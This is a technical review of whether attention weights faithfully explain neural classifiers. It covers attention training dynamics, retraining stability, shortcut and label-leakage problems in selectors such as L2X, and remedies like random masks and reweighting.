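Let L be the loss on one text and g the gradient of L with respect to the weighted sum c. The vector g points in the direction in which a small change to c would raise the loss fastest, so it depends on the output layer. Since c = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ, raising the weight aⱼ alone would change the loss at the rate g · hⱼ. But softmax weights always sum to one, so raising the score eᵢ increases aᵢ and takes weight from every other position in proportion to what it has:

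∂aᵢ/∂eᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and ∂aⱼ/∂eᵢ = −aᵢaⱼ for every other position j

Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂eᵢ = aᵢ (g · hᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ aⱼ (g · hⱼ) = aᵢ g · (hᵢ − c)

Training moves the score in the opposite direction, to lower the loss. For the classifier ŷ = σ(θ · c) with the usual logarithmic loss and a positive label, g equals −(1 − ŷ)θ, and the score eᵢ changes in proportion to

aᵢ (1 − ŷ) θ · (hᵢ − c)

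A token's score rises if its hidden state favours the correct label more than the current weighted average does.

For example, a positive text might have two key tokens, h₁ = (2, 0) and h₂ = (0, 2), and a filler token, h₃ = (0.1, 0.1). With equal weights, c is (0.7, 0.7). The table gives θ · (hᵢ − c) for three output layers.

| Output vector θ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
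| (0, 1) | −0.7 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

The filler loses weight with all three output layers, and the total weight on key tokens rises. But the output layer determines which key token gains weight, so the most-attended token differs between the first two output layers.

In practice the output layer also learns, and its update is proportional to (1 − ŷ)c, so θ moves towards whatever the attention weights currently emphasise. Suppose the random starting values give the three tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and θ starts near zero. The weighted sum c is then (0.83, 0.63), and after one step θ points in that direction. With θ equal to (0.83, 0.63), aᵢ θ · (hᵢ − c) is about 0.23 for token 1 and 0.05 for token 2, so token 1's score rises more than four times as fast, although it started with only a third more weight. A different random seed could have given token 2 the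 same advantage.

The calculation's main assumption is that each hidden state carries information only about its own token. A BiLSTM can carry information about "waste" to the full stop, so the filler's hidden state could also be (2, 0). The formula would still hold for positions, but the weight could fall on a token irrelevant to the task. The example also assumes that the three scores can change independently, but a real scoring function uses the same parameters for every text, so a change that helps one review also alters the weights in others.

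The result also depends on the text containing evidence for its label. If the same text had a negative label, the signs in the table would reverse, and with θ = (1, 0) both token 2 and the filler would gain attention. When a label reflects the absence of something, as in a hospital summary with no mention of diabetes, training may not consistently favour any token.

### Where the weights end up

The formula describes one small step. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied where many steps lead in a simple model. The model has fixed token vectors, one trainable vector p that sets the attention scores, and another, θ, that serves as the output layer. They define a token's score as Y θ · x, where x is the token's vector and Y is 1 or −1 depending on the label. The best token in a text is the one with the highest score, so which token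 is best depends on the output layer. In the example above, token 1 is best for (1, 0), token 2 is best for (0, 1), and the two tie for (1, 1).

With the output layer fixed, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent can concentrate all the weight on one token per text. The length of p grows without limit, which sharpens the softmax, and its direction converges to the one that separates the selected tokens from the rest by the widest margin. But the selected tokens are not always the best ones. The global result for gradient descent requires all tokens except the best one in a text to tie for second place, and convergence to the best direction is proved only for a single training text. In general, gradient descent that starts close enough to a "locally optimal" direction stays with it, and the tokens this direction selects only have to score higher than certain neighbouring tokens.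 The starting values can therefore change which tokens attention selects even if the prediction model stays the same.

Tarzanagh and colleagues' results for joint training are weaker. They describe the solutions with the lowest possible loss when the lengths of the two vectors are limited, as those limits increase, rather than the solutions gradient descent reaches. Under certain conditions, attention in these solutions selects the tokens that let the output layer separate the labels by the widest margin. That selection depends on the data and the token vectors, not on the starting output layer, so it would favour stable attention if ordinary training also reached it, but the paper leaves open whether it does.

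One of their conditions also requires the selected tokens to be strictly better than any alternative, which excludes texts with redundant tokens. In the three-token text, selecting token 1 or token 2 gives the same margin, and the review that contains both "dreadful" and "a waste of time" has the same redundancy. The theorem on joint training doesn't guarantee which would be selected in such cases. This exclusion is important because natural text often contains such repetition.

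### A good classifier can stop attention from improving

The factor (1 − ŷ) shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident of the correct label. Attention scores then hardly change, even if the weights are not yet concentrated on the key features.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, tested this effect on mosaics of five small photographs. The key photograph showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label, and the other four came from unrelated classes. They fixed the attention weight on the key photograph, divided the rest equally and trained only the classifier. When the fixed weight was moderately large, the training loss eventually fell to zero, so more weight on the key photograph would then have brought almost no benefit. They report that in joint training, attention improves quickly at first and falters later.

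This is specific to classifying a weighted sum. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also tested hard attention, in which the classifier receives one photograph at a time and the attention weights determine how much each error counts. Its loss stayed above zero as long as any weight remained on the background photographs, because these appear with every label. Training can therefore still lower the loss by moving weight to the key photograph. Hard attention learned slowly at the start, when the weights were nearly equal and the classifier received mostly background photographs.

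A more powerful prediction model can make attention worse at finding the important input. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) constructed a task with six classes and nine segments per input, each a point on a plane. A simple linear rule could have picked out the key segment every time. Their classifier was a two-layer network, which learned to tell the classes apart from a nearly even mixture of all nine segments before attention had learned to select the key one. The trained model was 100% accurate, but attention ranked the key segment first in only about 70% of inputs, and for three of the classes it gave more weight to a background segment.

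Attention can also miss the key segment when the classifier is weak. In another task constructed by Pandey and colleagues, with three classes and a linear classifier, attention learned to treat one class as background, and the classifier recognised that class by the different mixture that resulted. Accuracy was again 100%, but attention ranked the key segment first in only about 67% of inputs, although a linear solution with perfect attention existed. The tasks were designed to show that such failures can happen, so the percentages do not indicate how common the failures are.

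Their test on photographs is closer to ordinary practice. They used mosaics of nine images, so random attention would rank the key image first 11% of the time. The standard model was 95.0% accurate and ranked the key image first in 79.8% of cases. They then replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. Accuracy barely changed, at 95.8%, but the key image came first in 91.4% of cases. Both figures are averages over three runs. Accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one model over the other.

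### Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders

Jain and Wallace trained the same kind of attention with different encoders, though they did not retrain it with a new output layer. They used the BiLSTM and what they call the averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding through a single layer without using any other word. Wiegreffe and Pinter later used the same design for a token-level network that they allowed to learn its own weights.

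Jain and Wallace tested more tasks than the later exchange covered. Besides the two sentiment datasets, the two news datasets and the two sets of hospital summaries, they used tweets labelled for whether they mention an adverse drug reaction. For question answering they used CNN news articles and three tasks from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories. In the easiest bAbI task one sentence contains the answer, and in the others the model has to combine two or three sentences. They also used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither.

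#### Agreement with other measures of importance

For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with rankings by two other measures. The gradient measure is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

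The table gives the mean τ between attention and each measure. Where there are two values, the first is for class 0 (usually the negative class) and the second for class 1.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | Averaging encoder, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.40 |
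| 20News | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AgNews | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

On SNLI, the correlation between attention and gradient-based importance was 0.36 to 0.42 for the BiLSTM and 0.53 to 0.59 for the averaging encoder. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out importance was about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM, on average across the datasets. The gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with the BiLSTM's attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not agree strongly or consistently with standard importance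 scores unless the encoder is very simple.

Some of the averaging encoder's advantage follows from the arithmetic. A word in that model can affect the output only through its own hidden state, which the network multiplies by aᵢ. With the attention weights held fixed, its gradient is therefore aᵢ times another factor, and a ranking by gradient will tend to resemble a ranking by weight. Jain and Wallace note that the direct path from each word to the output makes this result unsurprising. Deleting a word is similar. The remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the sum changes by

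c′ − c = −aᵢ (hᵢ − c) / (1 − aᵢ)

which again contains aᵢ as a factor. With a BiLSTM, deleting a word also changes the hidden states and attention weights at other positions, so no such formula applies.

The comparison therefore shows that a word's weight is a better guide to its influence when the encoder processes words separately. Jain and Wallace never compared one model's weights with the other's, so their results do not show whether the two encoders gave high weights to the same words. The low correlations for the BiLSTM also do not prove that its attention missed the key features, since Jain and Wallace themselves say that the gradient and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth.

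The form of the attention layer also matters. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, repeated the BiLSTM experiment on SST and IMDb with their own code and found somewhat lower correlations, from 0.19 to 0.32 for gradients. They then trained models with sparsemax and compared only the words with non-zero weights, which avoids an arbitrary choice of k. The correlations rose to between 0.72 and 0.83 for gradients and between 0.82 and 0.91 for leave-one-out.

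Most of this improvement required a model with sparse attention. When Neely and Schouten kept softmax and compared only the top-ranked words, the gradient correlations reached only 0.31 to 0.42, which is weak support for the idea that irrelevant words had hidden strong agreement at the top of the list. The improvement also depended on the scoring function. The high figures come from the tanh form, and with dot-product scores the correlation with gradients on SST was 0.26 for negative sentences and 0.03 for positive ones. Even where the average was high, correlations varied a lot between texts, with standard deviations from about 0.32 to 0.53.

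#### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace next asked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. In the permutation test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and recorded the median change in output. In many texts the change was small even though one word held a large share of the weight. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. However, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot for positive Diabetes summaries. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are very reliable signs of the diagnosis.

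For each text, the adversarial search used an optimiser to look for several sets of attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original and from one another, measured by JSD, while giving almost the same output. The optimiser heavily penalised sets that moved the output by more than 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. Jain and Wallace then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within the limit. It was close to the maximum of 0.69 in a substantial number of texts. The weights were only slightly harder to alter in texts where attention was concentrated on one word. Positive Diabetes summaries were again an exception, with low JSD, while the negative summaries had high JSD.

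Some of these alternatives are less damaging than they appear from the numbers. In one bAbI story, John and Sandra both travel to the garden, so the word "garden" appears twice, and the question is where Sandra is. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the question-answering examples, the altered weights moved to another occurrence of the correct word, which could be expected to work in a BiLSTM. They also note that random shuffling had a much larger effect on CNN questions, where the model has to choose among many possible answers, than one would expect from a two-label task.

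Neither test retrains anything, but the gradient formula suggests how their results may relate to retraining. If each weight changes by δᵢ, with the changes summing to zero, then the input to the final sigmoid changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ θ · (hᵢ − c)

The same products θ · (hᵢ − c) determine how training changes the attention scores. If they are all near zero, changing the weights barely affects the output, so training does little to raise one position's score above another's. We should therefore expect attention to be least reproducible on texts where shuffling the weights barely changes the output.

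### Training again from a different random seed

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their main LSTM classifier from eight random seeds and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between each model's attention weights and the original model's. The weights were stable on SST but not on negative Diabetes summaries. This makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace's adversarial search found very different weights for those summaries.

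The Diabetes result fits the expectation from the formula, since altering the weights of a negative summary has little effect on the prediction. The SST result fits much less well. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary could move the SST weights almost arbitrarily far while barely changing the predictions, yet ordinary training repeatedly produced similar weights. Evidently, training can reproduce similar attention weights even when the predictions don't require them.

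One possible reason is that the word embeddings start from the same pre-trained values whatever the seed, because Wiegreffe and Pinter followed Jain and Wallace's setup. This could lead attention to the same words, such as "dreadful" and "brilliant", in every run. The eight-seed experiment does not include a different encoder or different embeddings, either of which would be a harder test.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the seed results without giving averages, but another of their runs gives a rough idea of the size of the differences. They trained a second LSTM only to match the first one's predictions, with the adversarial term set to zero. The average JSD between the two sets of weights was 0.043 on IMDb, 0.056 on Anemia, 0.075 on SST and 0.098 on Diabetes. These values are small compared with the maximum of 0.69, but in the earlier three-token example, moving a third of the weight on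 key tokens to the filler produced a JSD of only 0.064.

#### Accurate models with poor attention

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, retrained attention on data with planted key features. Each input was an unordered set of 250 items instead of a sentence. The encoder processed each item separately, which avoids the mixing of information between words that complicates the BiLSTM experiments.

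Each set's label depended on two kinds of key item, A and B, which were mixed with irrelevant ones. In the simplest task, a set was positive if it contained any A. In the "both" task, it had to contain A and B, and in the "only one" task, it had to contain one kind but not the other. The items were points drawn from normal distributions, images of handwritten digits (where A was 3 and B was 9), or protein measurements from single breast cancer cells.

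Haab and colleagues scored attention by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen key item has more weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. They first searched over many model designs, kept the five with the best validation accuracy for each task, and trained each one 100 times from different seeds. This copies what a developer who didn't know the key items would do.

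The table shows the mean AUC and how often attention was poor, meaning an AUC below about 0.65. The last two columns are for ensembles, which average the attention weights of 20 trained models.

| Items | Positive if the set contains | Mean AUC | Poor: single models | Poor: 20 models of one design | Poor: 20 models of several designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | any A | 0.75 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
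| Points | both | 0.59 | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Points | only one | 0.72 | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | any A | 0.80 | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | both | 0.69 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | only one | 0.84 | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | any A | 0.76 | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | both | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cells | only one | 0.77 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |

Attention usually gave key items more weight, but on most tasks a noticeable minority of models failed to do this, and on the "both" task with points a majority failed. The labels for that task are debatable because Haab and colleagues had to decide themselves that A and B should both count as important. The simplest task has no such ambiguity, and its failure rates ranged from 1.3% to 6.0%.

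Accuracy did not reliably show which models had failed. On the simplest task with points, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, but the AUC varied widely. Among the most accurate tenth of models that shared a design, the gap between the highest and lowest AUC was as large as 0.83, on the "only one" task with digits. Since the AUC cannot exceed 1, at least one of these accurate models scored 0.17 or less. It consistently gave key digits less weight than irrelevant ones, so anyone using its attention map to find the key digits would have picked the wrong images.

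The composition of the sets may explain part of this. A positive set in the simplest task contained about 125 key items out of 250, so even a plain average would carry a strong signal and attention could add little, much as in the news datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped. Haab and colleagues found that the failed models gave nearly uniform weight to most items, which fits this account. They also report that their results held for other proportions of key items except in extreme cases, such as when key items were very rare, where attention would matter most.

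Averaging the attention weights of 20 models helped in most cases, and mixing several designs usually worked better than repeating one. With mixed designs, poor attention disappeared on seven of the nine tasks. Repeating one design reduced the average failure rate on most tasks but failed badly for some designs. If most models of one design attend to the wrong items, averaging preserves the mistake. Haab and colleagues suspect that disagreement between models also weakens the average, and they propose majority voting as a possible remedy. Averaging also changes what the attention map describes, because the average weights are not those any single model used for its prediction.

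The designs in the search had different numbers of layers before and after the attention layer, so the prediction model varied too. Haab and colleagues left the effect of architecture to future work, and their results do not separate the effect of changing the prediction model from the effects of other design changes. The results do show that the seed alone can determine whether attention falls on the key items, as the planted articles in the beer reviews also suggested.

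### Attention heads in retrained language models

The attention heads in each layer of a language model are numbered arbitrarily, which complicates comparisons in a way that does not arise with single-layer classifiers. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their parameters, leaves the model's output unchanged. Comparing the third head of one model with the third head of another can therefore make attention appear to have changed when only the order of the heads differs.

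A better approach is to look for heads that do the same thing in each model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) does this for Pythia, a family of language models trained from several seeds. It tracks heads that attend mainly to the previous token. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text, in every run, but their positions in the network varied considerably between seeds and even more between different models. The same kind of attention can thus reappear reliably after retraining, even though the attention map from a fixed layer and head would look quite different.

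That result concerns a routine pattern that suits almost any text, so it is weak evidence of whether attention returns to the words that matter for a particular answer. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) covers attention heads more generally, in GPT-like models trained repeatedly from different random seeds. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and deeper models diverged more. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was much more stable than the heads. Retrained models can therefore form similar internal representations with different attention, just as the LSTM classifiers made similar predictions with different attention.

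In the later layers, unstable heads had more influence within their layer than stable ones, so an analyst cannot dismiss the variation as noise from heads that the model hardly uses. The heads varied much less between seeds when training used AdamW, a common optimiser that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Training settings like this may not noticeably affect the finished model's performance, so a developer could not tell from a benchmark score whether another training run would produce similar attention heads.

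Fine-tuning differs from other retraining because the attention starts from learned values. The attention can still change a lot, as it did in Ponnock's image experiments.

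## Attention weights that signal the answer to the prediction model

In the extreme combinatorial shortcut that Bai and colleagues describe, the attention layer puts the weight on the first word of positive texts and the last word of negative ones. This is possible because the layer can use the whole text when it computes the weights, so it can classify the text itself and pass the result to the prediction model through the position of the weight.

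This works only if the prediction model can tell positions apart, and a plain weighted sum discards word order. Bai and colleagues reply that many models add positional information to their embeddings, and that different positions tend to hold different words. A sum also retains some information about the words in it. If most of the weight goes to "the" in positive texts and to a comma in negative ones, the two sums point in different directions, and an output layer can learn which direction goes with which label.

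### Why joint training gives a biased estimate

Bai and colleagues call a set of attention weights a mask, m, and write x ⊙ m for the input after multiplying each part by its weight. For a text x with label y, they define the ideal mask as

m* = argminₘ L(E(Y | x ⊙ m), y)

where E(Y | x ⊙ m) is the expected label given the masked text and L is the loss. The ideal mask is therefore the one that makes the correct label easiest to predict from what remains visible. The definition requires an unbiased estimate of the expected label, one that reflects what the visible words normally indicate and nothing about how the mask came about.

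In practice the estimate comes from the prediction model, which ordinary attention trains on a skewed sample. Bai and colleagues compare masks to treatments in an experiment, where random assignment makes the groups comparable. Without random assignment, a study might find that uranium miners live as long as other people and conclude that mining is harmless, when the mines actually employ unusually strong people. The masks in an attention model are not randomly assigned either, because the attention layer computes each one from the text, which is related to the label.

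Suppose that early in training "the" happens to get slightly more weight in positive reviews. In the sample that the prediction model receives, a large weight on "the" then predicts a positive label, so the model learns to use it. Putting weight on "the" in positive reviews now lowers the loss. Training increases that weight further, since a token gains weight whenever its hidden state favours the correct label under the current output layer. With random masks, a large weight on "the" would be about equally common for both labels, so the prediction model would not learn to use it.

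### Four meaningless tokens

Bai and colleagues used IMDb film reviews to show that training finds such shortcuts. They allowed attention to fall on only nine tokens: the first five words of the review and four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", added to every review. The attention scores could still depend on the whole review. The word embeddings were pretrained and kept fixed so that training could not encode the label in them.

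The first prediction model added up the weighted embeddings before predicting the label (pooling). The second passed the weighted sequence through a recurrent convolutional neural network (RCNN), which takes word order into account. The table gives the share of attention on each default token, averaged over ten training runs.

| Prediction model | Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
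| Pooling | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Pooling | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

An even spread over nine tokens would put 44.4% of the weight on the four default tokens. With pooling, their share was well above that for both labels. "A" received 68.0% of the weight in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones, where the other three received nearly all of it. The weight on a token can therefore indicate the label even if the token itself appears in every review.

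The pattern repeated across runs, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a slight asymmetry in the embeddings. "A" lies a little closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three tokens lie closer to "bad". In their summary of the experiment, Bibal and colleagues write that the tokens' representations end up similar to those of "good" or "bad". But the embeddings were fixed, so the resemblance was there from the start and probably only determined which token marked which label.

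Replacing pooling with the RCNN lowered the share of attention on the default tokens by 51 points in positive reviews and by 8 points in negative ones. This comparison isolates the effect of the prediction model better than the earlier retraining experiments, because Jain and Wallace changed the encoder, and Haab and colleagues changed several parts of the design at once. Bai and colleagues do not report how much the ten runs varied. But even if the standard deviation was about 26 points, as it was for the runs on the beer reviews, a 51-point gap between two ten-run averages would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

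The total weight on the default tokens differed between positive and negative reviews by 25 points with pooling and by 68 points with the RCNN. The RCNN could have classified many reviews by whether the weight lay on the review's own words or on the default tokens, so the lower share does not mean that it relied less on the shortcut.

The totals can fairly be criticized because the opening words contained little useful information. An opening such as "I saw this film when" gives no hint of the verdict, so placing weight on "A" hardly means missing a more informative word. The experiment therefore cannot show how common shortcuts are when attention can fall anywhere in the text. The design also made a shortcut unusually useful, because information from the rest of the review could reach the prediction model only through the weights.

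However, the objection does not explain why attention settled on "A" for one label and on the other three tokens for the other label. If no token were informative, attention could settle on any of them, but the choice should not depend on the label. All the figures also come from the training set, which Bai and colleagues chose to show how the models fit the data, so they do not show that the signal was equally reliable on new reviews.

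### Random masks and reweighted examples

One of the two remedies that Bai and colleagues propose is random attention pretraining. The developer first trains the prediction model on texts with random masks, then freezes it and trains an attention layer to replace those masks. Because the prediction model no longer changes, it cannot adapt to a signal from the attention layer. Bai and colleagues say that this guarantees interpretability in theory. They also admit that the number of possible masks is enormous and that most of them are worthless, so the prediction model may learn a poor estimate.

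Their second remedy, mask-neutral learning, keeps the joint training but multiplies the loss on each example by

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 95 out of 100 reviews with a mask emphasising "A" are positive. Each of the 95 positive reviews gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each of the five negative reviews gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The weights in each group then add up to 50, so the emphasis on "A" no longer predicts the label. Bai and colleagues estimate P(y | m) by training another classifier to predict the label from the mask alone, alternating its updates with those of the main model.

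The derivation treats the training examples as a biased sample from an imaginary population in which masks and labels are independent. It assumes that an example's chance of selection depends only on its label and mask, and that selection leaves the overall frequencies of labels and masks unchanged. Bai and colleagues concede that the text may also influence selection, which seems likely because the attention layer computes the mask from the text.

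The derivation also assumes that every combination of label and mask has some chance of being selected. The paper's own extreme case violates this assumption. If every text with its attention weight on the first word is positive, and every text with its attention weight on the last word is negative, P(y | m) is always 1. With equal numbers of each label, every example then gets a weight of 0.5, and the reweighting changes nothing. The method therefore has to be applied before the mask fully determines the label.

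Applied to the experiment with default tokens, the remedies gave these shares of attention on the four tokens:

| Prediction model | Remedy | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | none | 68.3% | 93.5% |
| Pooling | random masks | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Pooling | reweighting | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| RCNN | none | 17.0% | 85.2% |
| RCNN | random masks | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| RCNN | reweighting | 20.5% | 20.8% |

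With either remedy, at least 79% of the weight went to the opening words, which weakens the objection that those words contained nothing useful. Bai and colleagues report that both remedies significantly reduced the weight on the default tokens, but when reweighting was used with the RCNN, the default tokens' share on positive reviews rose from 17.0% to 20.5%. Even so, the gap between labels, which is what could reveal the answer, almost disappeared.

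Random masks left a larger gap. With pooling, "C" still took 2.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 20.2% in negative ones. This is probably because the fixed prediction model had learned to associate embeddings near "bad" with negative reviews, and "C" lies slightly nearer to "bad". An attention layer that draws on the whole review can therefore use "C" to push the output towards "negative", even though the prediction model never adapted to that signal.

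The effect of each remedy also depended on the prediction model. Random masks left less weight on the default tokens with the RCNN than with pooling, while reweighting left less with pooling than with the RCNN. In their other experiments, Bai and colleagues also found that training on random masks worked better with powerful prediction models and that reweighting was more stable with simple ones.

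### An explainer that passes on the answer

The second half of their paper tests the remedies on L2X, a method for explaining another model's predictions. L2X trains two networks together. A selector picks a fixed number of words or pixels from each input, and a predictor tries to reproduce the explained model's output from that selection. Bai and colleagues also tried giving the selector the explained model's output. To score a selection, they hid everything else and checked whether the explained model still gave the same label as for the full input. The table shows how often the labels matched, averaged over ten runs.

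| Method | IMDb, 10 words | Yelp, 5 words | Handwritten 3 or 8, 25 pixels | Pullover or shirt, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| L2X given the output | 48.8% | 77.8% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| The same, with random masks | 97.1% | 99.0% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| The same, with reweighting | 94.3% | 87.7% | 99.8% | 95.4% |

On IMDb, giving the selector the answer made its selections far worse, and agreement was no better than chance. The selector tended to pick common words such as "and", or rare words that the software replaces with a single "unknown" marker. The predictor could learn what these choices meant because it trained alongside the selector, but the explained model had never learned their meaning.

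Each remedy beat ordinary L2X on three of the four datasets. Random masks failed on the handwritten digits, where agreement fell to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the prediction model learns little from a few random pixels because they seldom reveal the digit, whereas a few random words often reveal the sentiment of a review. High agreement still doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because a selector with access to the answer can choose whichever ten words push the explained model towards that answer, including words that had little influence in the full review.

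In a much more extreme example of a shortcut, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on all ten handwritten digits and let it select only one of 784 pixels, yet it reached 96.0% accuracy. They also proved that one selected feature is enough to encode the answer when the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels.

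Their test for such encoding, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator trained on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. The evaluator is never trained with the selector, so its predictions depend only on what the visible pixels normally indicate. On the pixels L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, similar to Bai and colleagues' first remedy. On the pixels REAL-X selected, its own predictor was 93.8% accurate and the evaluator was 86.7% accurate.

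### What random masks leave in place

Random masks stop the prediction model from learning to infer the answer from which inputs are selected, but the attention layer can still use hidden information to select them. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) prove that a selection leaks nothing only if its probability depends solely on the selected values, and not on the label or the hidden values.

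They tested four existing methods, including L2X and REAL-X, on inputs with ten binary features. Because they knew the exact formula for the label, they could calculate the highest accuracy a leak-free method could reach with any given number of features. All four methods exceeded that limit. REAL-X's result counts against Bai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, since REAL-X also trains its predictor on random masks. The leftover weight on "C" is also consistent with leakage.

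Ordinary attention cannot meet this condition. Softmax divides each score by a total over the whole text, so every weight depends on every token. Oosterhuis and colleagues also show that if all combinations of feature values are possible, a leak-free method must make its first choice without looking at the input. Their own method does this and then uses only the values it has already revealed to decide what to reveal next.

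Highlighted words can be relevant even when there is leakage in this strict sense. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three features, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation that shows a in the first case and b in the second always shows a relevant feature. Guessing the label from the value of a or b, without considering why it was shown, is right 70% of the time. Knowing that the method chose that feature raises this to 90%, because the choice reveals c, which the explanation never shows.

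Puli and colleagues call an explanation "encoding" when the choice of which features to show helps predict the label beyond what the shown values do. They measure this by the information the choice adds about the label once those values are known, which is zero exactly when there is no encoding. A test that includes this measure detected encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. Puli and colleagues also prove that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one when both may show only a few features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows a similar weakness in practice. It deliberately encoded predictions in sets of ten tokens from film reviews, and the EVAL-X evaluator still scored 83.7% on them, too high for the check to flag them as encoding.

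A more recent method, from *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), changes what the prediction model receives in place of hidden values. Replacing them with zeros lets the prediction model see which values were hidden. If a café's profit depends on the temperature, for example, the selector can set the temperature to zero on every warm day, and the prediction model can learn that zero means warm. The new method blends each value with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, so the prediction model cannot easily tell which values the selector has hidden. The two models can then train together without having to learn from every possible mask.

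Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, which seems to contradict Oosterhuis and colleagues because the two papers define leakage differently. Ellinson and colleagues count leakage only when the predictor exploits the pattern of which values are hidden. Oosterhuis and colleagues also count any case where that pattern depends on the hidden values themselves. The selector in *Hide&Seek* reads the full input before setting its mask, so it would also fail this stricter condition. Even under their own definition, Ellinson and colleagues can guarantee the absence of leakage only if the replacement values respect the relationships between features. In practice, they draw the replacements independently instead. These are harder to exploit than zeros, and they report no leakage in their experiments.

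### A control for the frozen-weight test

Jethani and colleagues criticise evaluations that train a new model on masked inputs, because the new model can learn to predict the label from which inputs are masked. Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic has the same weakness. The token-level network trains with the LSTM's attention weights, so it could learn that weight on "the" means "positive", and part of its gain could come from information about the label that leaks through the weights.

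Their adversary provides some evidence that an LSTM's weights don't automatically contain a code that a simpler network can use. The token-level network had the same opportunity to learn a code from the adversary's weights, but scored poorly with them on IMDb. The comparison is imperfect, because the adversary's training rewarded weights for differing from the original ones. The original attention was trained together with an output layer on the true labels, the setup that produces shortcuts. But it could place weight anywhere in the text, so a shortcut was less necessary than for the models restricted to nine tokens.

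A simple control would be to predict the label from the frozen weights alone, as the extra classifier in mask-neutral learning does. Accurate predictions would mean that the weights contain information about the label, but poor predictions would not rule out leakage. The token-level network ignores word order, so any code it used would have to depend on which words received the weight, and this can't be determined from the weights alone.

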